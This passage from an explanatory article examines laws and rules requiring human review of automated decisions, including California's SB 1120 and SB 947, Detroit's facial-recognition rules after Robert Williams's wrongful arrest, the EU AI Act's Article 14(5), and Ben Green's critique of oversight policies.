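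The law covers reviews after treatment as well as before, and "other software tool" is broad enough to include a system as simple as PxDx. A doctor who refused a claim in 1.2 seconds could hardly have considered the patient's history. But although the law guarantees access to the evidence, it sets no minimum review time, doesn't stop the tool from showing its recommendation first, and doesn't require an independent view.

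California's new No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) bans employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the output of an automated system. An earlier draft required an employer who relied mainly on such a system to order an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to a California legislative committee analysis. CDF Labor Law (2026) describes a looser requirement in the version that passed, under which the reviewer must corroborate the output with the data behind it "or other relevant supporting information". If the reviewer can't, or finds the output misleading, the employer may not rely on it.

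That "or" matters because the choice of source can change the result. Suppose a warehouse system logs a worker as idle for two hours when her scanner was broken. A manager who consults the scanner log will confirm the error, but one who asks the worker's supervisor may discover the fault. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that the reviewer could end up checking the machine against its own numbers. The law applies from 1 July 2027, so no court has yet decided how much corroboration is enough.

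### Separate verification of a face match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had nothing to do with. The case against him grew in three steps:

1. A facial recognition search compared a blurry image from the shop's security video with a database and returned an old driving licence photo of Williams.
2. A detective put his photo in a line-up with pictures of other men.
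3. A security contractor picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the video.

Police held him for about 30 hours. The witness who confirmed the machine's match had used the same video as the machine, so her confirmation was not independent. Even someone who had seen the theft would have added less than one might expect, because facial recognition returns people who resemble the image, and a witness could easily mistake an innocent person who looks similar for the thief.

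By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight people in the US, including Williams, who were wrongly arrested after a face match. Three of the arrests were in Detroit. The true number is uncertain because police don't always tell defendants that they used facial recognition.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and changed its rules. Police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up. Before they put a matched person in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime, such as phone records placing them at the scene. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

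Article 14(5) of the AI Act instead prohibits anyone from acting on a remote biometric system's identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. One of them may be the system's operator, according to recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The article doesn't require either person to find evidence beyond the images, and it doesn't prevent them from seeing the system's match. Two people who compare the same blurry picture with the same lookalike can easily make the same mistake. Detroit's rule would have helped Williams more, because it requires new evidence.

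The EU rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so a case like Williams's could fall outside it.

### Can a review requirement do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green surveys 41 policies and objects to them on two grounds. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker who was supposed to catch it.

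Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to review the justification and the evidence.

The first half of his objection has good support. Even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggested a wrong grade. There is less evidence for the second half. Cigna's doctors signed refusals because the law required a doctor's signature, which fits his account, but one company's conduct can't show that governments adopt worse algorithms because a human must sign. To test that, researchers would need to compare agencies that face a review requirement with similar ones that don't.

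Defenders of human review reply that the failures come from bad conditions. They argue that a reviewer with the evidence, enough time and real authority can catch errors, and that an organisation can measure whether she does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Cigna's process could have passed a short checklist, since a licensed doctor signed every refusal and had the power to withhold the signature. It would probably have failed an experiment that slipped wrongly flagged claims into the batches.

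A useful test of reviewers needs cases with known answers, so that evaluators can count false acceptances and false alarms. Counting how often reviewers overrule the AI isn't enough, because the arbiters in the London screening study overruled correct warnings as well as false ones.

The reply also lacks evidence from laws in operation. Article 14's duties and SB 947 don't apply yet. SB 1120 has applied for almost two years and lets regulators inspect insurers' tools, but it doesn't require insurers to publish how often their professionals disagree with a tool or how long those professionals spend on each file. Detroit has too few known wrongful arrests for a change in their number to show whether the new rules work.
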